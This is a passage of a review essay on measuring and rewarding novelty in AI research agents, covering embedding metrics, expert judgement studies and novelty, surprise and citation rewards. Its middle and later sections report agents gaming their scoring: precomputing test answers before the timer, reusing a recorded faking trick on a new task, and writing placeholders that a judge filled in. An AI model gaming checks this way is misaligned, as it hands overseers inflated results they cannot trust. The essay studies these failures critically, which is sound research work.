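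Embeddings are also only a rough guide to novelty. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested the embedding model that Tang and Yang used. Three annotators rated how much each of 300 solutions to machine learning problems differed from the agent's earlier attempts. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the average embedding distance to those attempts, 0.59 with the distance to their centre, and 0.73 with GPT-5's judgments. Breadth relies on average distances, so a gap of 7.5% could partly reflect differences in wording or subject that an expert would not count as differences between ideas.

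Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, sorted ideas into types instead of using embeddings. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they worked out which four to eight earlier papers had probably inspired it. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then proposed ideas based on the same earlier papers. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also labelled every human and model idea with one of seven reasons for doing the study, such as a contradiction or a lack of evidence, and one of seven kinds of method.

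Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the AI ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Chen and colleagues measure variety by normalized entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* / log 7, where *p* is the share of ideas with each of seven labels. It is 1 if all the labels are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same label. For labels describing the reason behind each study, the entropy was 0.93 for the human papers and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models.

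Part of this difference probably comes from the task. The models were prompted to look for gaps across the papers they received, which invites ideas that connect those papers. The human authors had no such prompt. The difference was smaller for methods, where the models scored between 0.72 and 0.88 and the human papers scored 0.92.

Most of the ideas looked fine individually. The labelling model flagged fewer than 1 in 200 of the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as superficial combinations. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside science. On average, customers were more interested in buying AI-generated product ideas than human ones, and the AI ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. But the AI ideas were also more similar to each other, and the difference ranged from small to very large depending on the measure.

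The finding that AI ideas are less varied as a set has therefore held up with different models, measures and subjects. The size of the difference is much less certain, because it depends on the measure and the instructions in the prompt.

### Why distance makes a poor reward

Distance between embeddings is easy to calculate, so a designer might use it to measure interestingness. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, tested how well this distance separates novel papers from familiar ones. The table gives the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen novel paper above a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

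| Measure | Machine learning | Medicine | Novel medical papers against familiar machine learning papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest earlier papers | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.362 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with ten related papers | 0.813 | 0.616 | 0.597 |
| Relative density | 0.820 | 0.765 | 0.795 |

Distance from other papers measured novelty well within machine learning, but it did worse than guessing when the test mixed machine learning and medicine. Papers are closer together in some fields than in others, and the novel medical papers tended to have closer neighbours than the familiar machine learning papers. An agent rewarded for distance could therefore raise its score by moving to a field where papers are far apart, without having a better idea. Tang and Yang mostly avoid this problem by comparing ideas with papers from the same research area.

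As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose *relative density*, which compares an idea's isolation with that of each of the 100 papers closest to it. An idea scores 80 if it is at least as isolated as 80 of those papers. This corrects for how crowded a field is, and the scores in the table are much more even.

The test is fairly easy, though. Wang and colleagues used recent papers from leading venues as the novel examples and highly cited older papers from the same venues as the familiar ones, so a measure can do well by recognising which subjects already have many follow-up papers. The test doesn't show whether a measure can tell an original paper from a dull one published in the same month, which an agent choosing its next project would need to do.

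### What agents build

Agents can also be original in how they solve a problem that somebody else has set. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a search program or training a model to solve visual maths problems, and allowed 2 to 12 hours for each. Every model tried each task three times, and the researchers took the highest-scoring of the three solutions, 252 in total. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into types, and the researchers then checked every solution it had called novel.

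Only 3 of the 252 solutions (1.2%) passed that check. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture was moving. In another, LongCat 2.0 found a small set of bits that an entire image classifier depended on. The largest group, with 111 solutions (44%), combined several established techniques.

Another 16 solutions (6.3%) exploited the scoring through *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In one task, agents had to write a fast program to count the edits needed to turn one string of text into another, for a million pairs of strings. A Claude agent worked out how the test generated its random pairs, calculated all the answers before the timer started, and looked them up during the test. Agents that departed from standard techniques were therefore more likely to be exploiting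 the scoring than to have found a validated new approach.

The ratio of 16 to 3 is less reliable than it looks. Li and colleagues told the classifier to reject novelty when in doubt, and their manual check could remove solutions from the novel group but not add any the classifier had missed. Choosing the best of three attempts probably also favours exploits, because a successful exploit scores very highly. The tasks rewarded speed and accuracy, so a sensible human engineer would also have relied mainly on established techniques. The study is good evidence that agents find exploits without being asked to, but only weak evidence of how original they could be if originality were the goal.

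Agents can also carry exploits from one task to another. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from a finished task and use them on a new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a way of faking work as a useful technique. On the new task, it calculated an answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster.

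Unlike Li and colleagues, Bhushan and colleagues compared agents' solutions with human ones. They ran agents on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model. Each competition had between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions for comparison. GPT-5 rated how much each solution differed from the most similar human ones, on a scale from 0 to 4. Solutions by agents using GPT-5 averaged 1.42, almost twice the 0.74 average for solutions that would have earned a human a gold medal. But only 21% of those agents' runs did well enough to earn any medal.

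Unusual approaches did not lead to better results. In one run on photographs of diseased cassava leaves, the agent reached the top novelty score by its fourth attempt, then spent six more attempts refining the approach without meaningful improvement. More generally, trying something different from the previous attempt barely correlated with a change in performance (−0.02 for GPT-5). The correlation was also weak for human competitors (−0.11).

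Li and colleagues found almost no novelty, whereas Bhushan and colleagues found more than in the work of gold medallists, because the two groups define novelty differently. Li and colleagues count only approaches outside the usual techniques for a task, while Bhushan and colleagues count any substantial difference from what people tried in the same competition. The medallists also had good reason to be conventional, since they posted their solutions after the competition had ended, when they could learn from the winners.

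Bhushan and colleagues also scored the novelty of solutions written for a completely different competition. These averaged 2.39, well above any agent's real attempts. An agent could therefore get a high novelty score by solving the wrong problem.

These findings don't rule out original work by AI systems. As Bhushan and colleagues mention, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that an internal model had made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That fits Tang and Yang's finding that AI ideas mostly apply new methods to existing questions, since open problems are existing questions. Mathematicians can also check whether a proof works, so a strange approach that fails does little harm.

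### Human scientists who use AI tools

Scientists who use AI tools may also be concentrating on fewer topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. In most of these papers, people chose the question and used fairly conventional machine learning to analyse data, so the results don't show how autonomous agents behave.

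Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than equally large samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a sign that researchers were concentrating on popular topics without building on each other's work.

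Hao and colleagues use embeddings to measure the breadth of a sample of papers as the distance from its centre to its most distant paper. A single unusual paper can change that figure a lot, but they also found more concentration using a second measure, based on how evenly papers are spread across topics. Embeddings may also be similar for papers that all mention neural networks, even if the papers study different things.

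The result compares two groups of papers, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't mean the natural sciences as a whole became 4.63% narrower. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive, or more interested in popular topics.

The best explanation Hao and colleagues found for the narrowing is the availability of data. AI papers cluster in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity and funding had almost no relationship with how much people used AI there. If this explanation is right, a tool that supplies data where there was none should have the opposite effect.

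AlphaFold seems to have drawn researchers to many proteins whose shapes nobody had worked out by experiment. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They have found no similar shift in early-stage drug development so far. They did not test autonomous agents, but agents that work only with existing datasets could easily drift towards the same topics, those with plenty of data. If so, giving them new data or the means to collect it may encourage exploration more than telling them to be original.

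## Expert judgement of AI research proposals

An AI research agent can propose hundreds of ideas in an afternoon, so somebody has to choose the few worth testing. *Research taste* is the ability to tell in advance which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. If experts have it, developers could train agents to match their judgements. But there is little evidence that experts can recognise a good direction before anyone has tried it.

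### Ratings before and after the work

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide who had written them. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews. On average, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, a difference that was not statistically significant.

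The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study seemed to care much more about novelty than feasibility. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. They also agreed very little. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether both halves sorted the same ideas into the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

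Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from the first study. The agent had produced 24 of these ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, as plans | AI ideas, as papers | Human ideas, as plans | Human ideas, as papers |
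|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but the differences were not significant when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

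The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a plan tend to assume it will work. One wrote that if the experiments succeeded, "it would be a solid paper worthy of acceptance at any conference". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method beat a simple alternative, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

The way the agent chose its ideas may explain some of the drop. It wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a language model picked the most promising. Picking from so many favours ideas that look better than they are, and nobody filtered the human ideas this way. The 24 AI ideas in the second study may also have scored high by chance in the first round. Their overall score was 5.38, while the average for the ideas the agent had picked was about 4.8. But a return to that average would explain less than a third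 of the drop.

An idea's score as a plan was almost uncorrelated with its score as a paper. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. For novelty, it was −0.02 and −0.08. With so few ideas, the true correlations could still be around 0.3, so experts may still have some foresight.

These results are a reason not to reward agents for how novel experts find their proposals. Under such a reward, the agent would have scored 0.87 points higher than the human researchers, although reviewers found its finished papers slightly less novel than the human researchers' papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far weaker than current models, and all the ideas were about prompting, so the results are better evidence about the weakness of judging plans than about what agents can do now.

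### What scientists would pursue themselves

Scientists may judge ideas differently when they are deciding how to spend their own time. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited researchers who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses. Twenty-six language models had proposed answers to the puzzle behind each paper without seeing its authors' hypotheses. Each participant rated five of these answers from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

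Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how probable they thought it was. When two hypotheses were otherwise equal, scientists were 0.31 points more willing to pursue one they rated a point more probable. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and an extra point for novelty added 0.12. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. They considered these more probable and feasible but less novel.

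These figures alone don't establish Bao and colleagues' conclusion that scientists are averse to risk. A scientist who is indifferent to risk will also prefer the more probable of two equally valuable hypotheses, and the survey did not ask how valuable the answers would be.

The reviewers in the 2024 study gave novelty much more weight than the scientists in the survey did. The reviewers were judging other people's plans, while the scientists were considering work they might do themselves. The studies also cover different fields and use different statistics, so the comparison is loose. Still, a developer who collects ratings should expect the wording of the question to matter. Asking "How good is this proposal?" may lead raters to give novelty more weight than asking "Would you work on this?"

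All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their answers. The most cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated them about as novel, feasible and probable as the others did.

Language models may be poor substitutes for these experts. Bao and colleagues asked three language models to rate the same hypotheses, and none of the models' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The models rated almost everything as fairly good. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. An agent that scores its own ideas could easily be too generous in the same way.

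Training on the scientists' ratings helped. Bao and colleagues trained their model on pairs of hypotheses that one scientist had rated differently, whereas other researchers have trained models to predict citations. In biology, their model picked the hypothesis the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time. However, a version trained only on novelty picked the more feasible of two medical hypotheses just 41% of the time, and the more probable one 44% of the time. Rewarding an agent for predicted novelty could therefore push it towards hypotheses that experts consider less feasible and less likely to be true.

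### Missing null hypotheses

The models almost never proposed that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so significantly less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors proposed such a null hypothesis, none of the models did. One likely reason is that journals publish few null results, so models see few of them in training.

The models did better on variety. Hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as diverse as those from human authors, whereas studies usually find AI ideas less varied. But people chose the puzzles, so the result is weak evidence of how varied the questions would be if the models chose them.

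Bao and colleagues built a simulation to illustrate what a shortage of null results could do to a field. In it, using more AI produces more studies, which averages out random errors. But it also makes their errors more alike, adds shared blind spots and hides more null results.

A simplified calculation shows that more studies may not help if their errors are more correlated. If each study's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* studies has an error variance of σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. This variance is 0.19σ² for ten studies with a correlation of 0.1, and slightly higher, at 0.21σ², for a hundred studies with a correlation of 0.2.

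The simulation also assumes that other scientists see 25% of null results from human research but only 15% under full automation. Suppose an effect is really zero and every estimate below zero counts as a null result. The visible estimates then average 0.48 standard errors above zero for human research and 0.59 under full automation. Most of this bias is therefore already present in human research, and automation makes it worse.

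In the simulation, a field learns most when AI does some but not all of the work. The best share for AI is lower in mature fields, which already have many studies, and hiding null results reduces knowledge further. Bao and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as evidence, because they did not estimate the inputs from data. The best share is below 100% largely because they assumed that the benefits of more studies level off while the harms keep growing. Those assumptions would be weaker for a developer who published every null result and used models that make different mistakes.

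### Choosing between AI safety proposals

Good judgement is especially important for *automated alignment research*, the use of AI agents to research how to make AI systems behave as intended. Much of this work consists of *fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success, so competent judges may disagree about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

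Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often researchers who had not talked to each other preferred the same proposal.

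| Agreement between researchers | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |
| Judgements made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Baig and colleagues found that agreement rose from 53% to 68% only after discussion and only among judgements made with strong confidence. Discussion did not help when they included every judgement. The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be between 56% and 80%.

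Baig and colleagues also used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. About a third arose because someone misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can often settle these. Another 44% arose because people expected different things to work or weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, and these disagreements can persist even after long discussion.

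Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for the final benchmark. They estimate that another researcher would choose the proposal labelled as better 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the average was about 52%.

The 60% is less impressive than it looks, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. This comparison is rough, since real models tend to make similar mistakes. There are signs, however, that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different research questions.

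Fable 5 scored only 31% when both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question better, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, so some of the gap between models and researchers may be fairly easy to fix. Some people have also suggested that agents could make up for poor taste by trying many different approaches.

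### What the filters leave out

Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. These filters remove close calls, so the 77% describes choices that at least one expert found clear. A developer with enough computing time for one project may have to choose between two proposals that both look good, and TASTE offers little evidence about such choices.

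The confidence filter may also remove proposals on unfamiliar subjects, because researchers are likely to be less sure about them. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, the benchmark leaves out some of the most novel proposals.

Filtering also gave a few people a large influence, with two of the ten researchers supplying 65 of the 92 preferred answers. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, even though Baig and colleagues limited how often a proposal could appear. Without those four, 52 pairs remain and the researchers' estimated agreement falls to about 70%.

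The estimate of 77% could be too high or too low. Baig and colleagues checked the filters on the same ratings they used to build the benchmark, which probably raises the estimate somewhat. But they often had to compare scores from two different people, who may use the scale differently, and this could lower it. When they used only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this was possible for only 50 pairs.

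The researchers may also have been rewarding novelty. They tended to prefer the proposal that a model rated as more novel, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 across five models. They tended to reject the one rated as more tractable (−0.29 to −0.42), and their preferences correlated only weakly with rated importance (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers might have rated the proposals differently than the models did. But the scoring guide defined the lowest score as a "typical LLM idea", which may have encouraged researchers to favour unusual proposals. An agent trained on their preferences could learn to favour unusual proposals too.

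### Predicting a paper's missing experiments

Another way to test judgement is to see whether a model can plan the experiments a good paper needs. In a small test from July 2026, seven models read only the main finding from each of four AI safety papers. Each model proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether these matched those in the papers.

The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Between them, the models predicted all eight missing experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. The other five involved a training technique that no model connected with the main finding. More advanced models were not reliably better, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat Fable 5 on all four papers.

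A model might do well on this test because it remembers the paper. The test's author first checked for this by asking models whether they recognised each paper, and two Claude models claimed to recognise one from around the end of 2025. A reader pointed out that one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had come out in October 2025, before the paper existed. The test's author agreed that the check was unreliable and asked the models to guess authors' names from titles instead. No model named any of that paper's authors.

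The reader doubted that any model had memorised the papers and was more worried about the small samples. Memorisation would also make models look better than they are, so it can't explain why they did so badly on the hardest paper.

A more basic problem is that researchers run only some of the experiments worth running, so a model gets no credit for a good experiment that they didn't think of or couldn't afford. The model was also told not to repeat the main experiment, which might be the most useful next step if the finding is surprising.

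### Agreement is not correctness

TASTE and the paper-completion test both measure whether a model makes the same choices as particular people. Nobody has carried out both proposals in each TASTE pair to see which was more useful, so a model that disagrees with the researchers could be right.

High agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if people make independent mistakes. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two researchers are equally good at spotting it. If their mistakes are independent and each is right 87% of the time, they will agree 77% of the time. But if both prefer whatever is fashionable, and fashion is unrelated to quality, they could still agree 77% of the time while each is right only half the time.

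Low agreement is also consistent with researchers having some taste. If their mistakes are independent, two researchers who are each right 62% of the time would agree 53% of the time, matching the original result. That accuracy would help a developer choose among hundreds of projects, especially if several researchers rated each one.

Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing judgements of proposals with results. The follow-up by Si and colleagues did this and found almost no relationship, but it measured results by reviewers' opinions of the finished papers, which are not the same as scientific value.

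Benchmark scores are a more objective test. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models can predict which of two ideas will perform better on a set of benchmarks. Without special training, leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses results from public leaderboards to train small models for the same task.

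A model trained this way learns from what worked rather than from what experts liked. But a leaderboard only compares methods on a problem that somebody has already chosen to measure. We can't learn from it whether the problem was worth working on, and many questions in AI safety have no leaderboard.

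## Experiments that reward novelty, surprise, citations or replication

Researchers have to change an agent's score and see what it does, because ratings of proposals can't show how the agent will behave once its score depends on them. They have tried scores based on novelty, surprise, citations and replication. Some experiments use the score to steer a search and leave the language model unchanged. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Training is the harsher test of a reward, because the model gets thousands of chances to find a shortcut to a high score.

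### Novelty as a guard against repetition

The idea of rewarding novelty alone comes from simulated evolution. Around 2010, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in mazes. The obvious reward is how close a robot gets to the exit, but if there is a dead end near the exit, that reward leads the robots into it and keeps them there. Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search* ignored the exit. It scored each robot by how far its final position was from the *k* nearest final positions of other robots:

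novelty = (sum of the distances to the *k* nearest positions) / *k*

In a difficult maze, robots bred for ending up somewhere new found the exit far more often than robots bred for getting close to it.

Rewarding novelty works in a maze because the floor area is limited, so robots that keep going to new places will eventually reach the exit, and because a robot's measured position changes only when it moves. But there is no end to the useless research ideas that nobody has had, and an idea's measured position depends partly on its wording.

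Novelty is more useful alongside a test of whether each idea is right. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, built a system called ExperiGen that looks for patterns in data, such as what makes people click on a headline. One agent proposes a hypothesis, aiming for a high value of

plausibility + novelty relative to the findings so far

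Both terms are instructions in the prompt, and the model judges how well an idea meets them. No program calculates either one. A second agent then tests the hypothesis, and the first revises it for a few rounds. During these rounds the first agent stops looking for novelty and tries to rule out other explanations for the same pattern.

In speeches from the US Congress, for example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" seemed to identify Republicans. ExperiGen found that whichever party holds the majority uses the phrase more, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. It rejected the hypothesis, which an earlier method had accepted.

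Sengupta and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and counted the statistically significant hypotheses that remained.

| Version of ExperiGen | Headlines | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 18 | 16 |
| No request for novelty | 10 | 9 |
| No list of earlier findings | 11 | 10 |
| No revision after the first test | 8 | 7 |
| Prediction accuracy in place of significance tests | 5 | 5 |

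Without the request for novelty, the system found 44% fewer significant hypotheses on both datasets, because it kept rewording the two or three most obvious patterns. Showing the agent its earlier findings without asking for something different was no better than hiding them. The table gives only one count for each version, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Testing and revising seem to matter at least as much as the request for novelty.

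ExperiGen's novelty term measures difference from the agent's own findings, so it stops the agent from repeating itself without penalising it for confirming what others have found. The AI Scientist, by contrast, filters out ideas that resemble published papers. When Sengupta and colleagues searched the literature, about 40% of ExperiGen's significant hypotheses were missing from earlier peer-reviewed work, so most of the rest had presumably appeared before.

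### Novelty as the main goal

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes an experiment that made novelty almost the whole reward. The model proposed an idea, and a search retrieved four related papers. The reward had two parts:

- **Format:** 1 point if the answer followed the required layout.
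- **Novelty:** 1 point if 10 × (1 − *s*) was above 5, where *s* is the average cosine similarity between the idea and the four papers.

An idea therefore earned the novelty point if its average similarity was below 0.5. Training raised the average novelty score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 49.36 to 62.06. Before training, the model suggested combining two existing tools when asked for a way to predict the three-dimensional structure of RNA. After training, it proposed a two-branch neural network with a built-in physics simulator and a module for estimating uncertainty. The second answer is more specific, but nobody built either design to see whether it worked.

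The formula has loopholes. An idea with similarities of 0.95, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30 to the four papers has an average of 0.475, so it earns the novelty point even though it nearly duplicates one of them. The reward also doesn't measure whether the idea would work or whether it answers the question. If the search for papers is based on the question, a well-formatted idea on an unrelated topic could earn full marks. If the search is based on the idea, the model can use unusual words that make the search miss the most similar papers.

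The threshold does have one advantage, in that an idea that passes it earns nothing extra for being more unusual. The researchers themselves warn that optimising for novelty alone risks "ungrounded or implausible ideas", and recommend adding rewards for rigour or feasibility.

An agent may still earn a high score for novelty by retelling a published paper when a language model is the judge. In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 50 ideas from papers published in 2025, removed identifying details, and gave them to four automated evaluators, three of which could look up earlier work. The evaluators rated between 42% and 100% of the ideas as novel. The one that rated all of them as novel had retrieved the original paper for 80% of them.

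Models do find such tricks during training. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to propose good ideas, but thought language models were better at detecting similarity than novelty. They gave the model a question from a recent, well-reviewed paper that the model had not seen. A judge compared the model's answer with the paper's abstract and awarded 1 point if the methods matched.

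The model learned to write only a placeholder, such as "... your answer here ...", instead of an answer. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, compared that idea with the abstract, and found an excellent match. The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then climbed to almost 1 by the eleventh. Salimi and colleagues discovered this by reading answers that had earned the reward. They also saw the model pad its ideas, keep them vague, or add irrelevant detail.

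These tricks exploited a judge that rewarded similarity to a published idea, so they are evidence about automated judges in general rather than about novelty specifically. Salimi and colleagues also tried a judge that scored novelty as a conference reviewer would, and report that it introduced "novelty-manipulation artifacts". Novelty scores are especially vulnerable to such tricks because no experiment can correct the judge's opinion.

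Salimi and colleagues' final judge has two agents debate each idea and a third decide. It awarded no undeserved points on 177 examples labelled by experts. But based on its reported accuracy and recall, it rewarded only about 17 of them, so the true share of undeserved awards could still be as high as about 16%. They also used the same examples to choose among more than 50 versions of the judge, which probably makes the result look better than it would on new examples.

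Experts rated the trained model's ideas higher than the original model's for novelty (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13 against 3.29). Some of the novelty gain may come from selection, because the trained model could choose the most novel of ten attempts.

### Surprise

An agent that looks for surprises can get stuck on noise. Imagine a robot that earns a reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. In front of a television showing static, it will fail forever and never look away. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward that avoids this *noisy-television problem*, now usually called *learning progress*:

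reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

The robot gets no reward for observing static, which it never gets better at predicting, or a familiar room, where it has little left to learn.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, apply a related idea to research. Their system receives a dataset but no question. It proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it, and measures how far the result changes a language model's belief. To measure belief, it asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result. If the model answers "true" *k* times before and *m* times after, its beliefs are

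before: Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)

after: Beta(1 + *k* + *m*, 1 + 2*n* − *k* − *m*)

A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, with an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after seeing the evidence. It is rewarded only if the average crosses 0.5, so becoming more confident in an existing opinion earns no reward.

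The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results along its branch. It decides which branch to extend by comparing

(surprises in the branch / visits to it) + *C* × √(2 log(visits to its parent) / visits to it)

The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, and the second favours branches with few visits. The constant *C* sets the balance between exploitation and exploration. Agarwal and colleagues tested this search on 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than the other methods they tried and did best on 17 of the datasets.

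People with advanced degrees in science or engineering then rated more than 500 hypotheses found with four different rewards.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising | Interesting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's own rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's own rating of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's own rating of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

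Measuring the change in belief was a far better way to find results that surprised people than asking the model whether it was surprised. But the results were no more interesting or useful than those found with the other rewards. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. But the raters may have judged usefulness well enough, and the surprising results may not have been more useful.

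A fluke earns the same reward as a real discovery if the model's answers are the same. Suppose the system uses a dataset of schools to test whether those whose names start with a vowel get better exam results. Before the test, the model is asked ten times and answers "true" once, so its belief is Beta(2, 10), with an average of 0.17. By chance, the test gives p = .03. The model now answers "true" all ten times, and its belief becomes Beta(12, 10), with an average of 0.55. The average has crossed 0.5, and the surprise is about 4.1 (using natural logarithms).

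A weak test can also produce a false surprise by failing to detect something true. This matters here because most of the surprises in the study turned belief into disbelief. Suppose the model believes 1,000 hypotheses and is right about 950 of them. With a statistical power of 0.8, the tests will miss 190 of the true ones and correctly find no effect for 47.5 of the 50 false ones. If the model treats every null result as a refutation, 80% of these surprises will be wrong. With a power of 0.99, about 17% will be wrong.

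The search may then build on the mistake, because it is more likely to explore a branch that produced a surprise. Further tests on the same data will often reproduce the same fluke. The system also records the model's initial belief without showing it earlier results, and it removes duplicate hypotheses only at the end, so a reworded version of the vowel hypothesis could count as a surprise again. A reward based on learning progress would shrink as the agent learned.

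Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 experiments on one dataset and found that about 98% were valid and correctly coded. This suggests that bugs were rare, but correct code can still produce a fluke. A simple safeguard would be to set aside part of each dataset and give the reward only if the surprising result also appears there.

### Citations

Citations are a large, free source of human judgements. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations. They trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise.

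The larger of the judge's two main versions was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training and slightly better than GPT-5.4 (81.6%). A choice counted as correct only if the judge made it with the papers in both orders. The judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Training also improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs matched by topic, or by author and institution, so the gains didn't come only from recognising famous names or popular fields.

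Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. The model writes several ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every pair:

reward for an idea = comparisons won / number of other ideas

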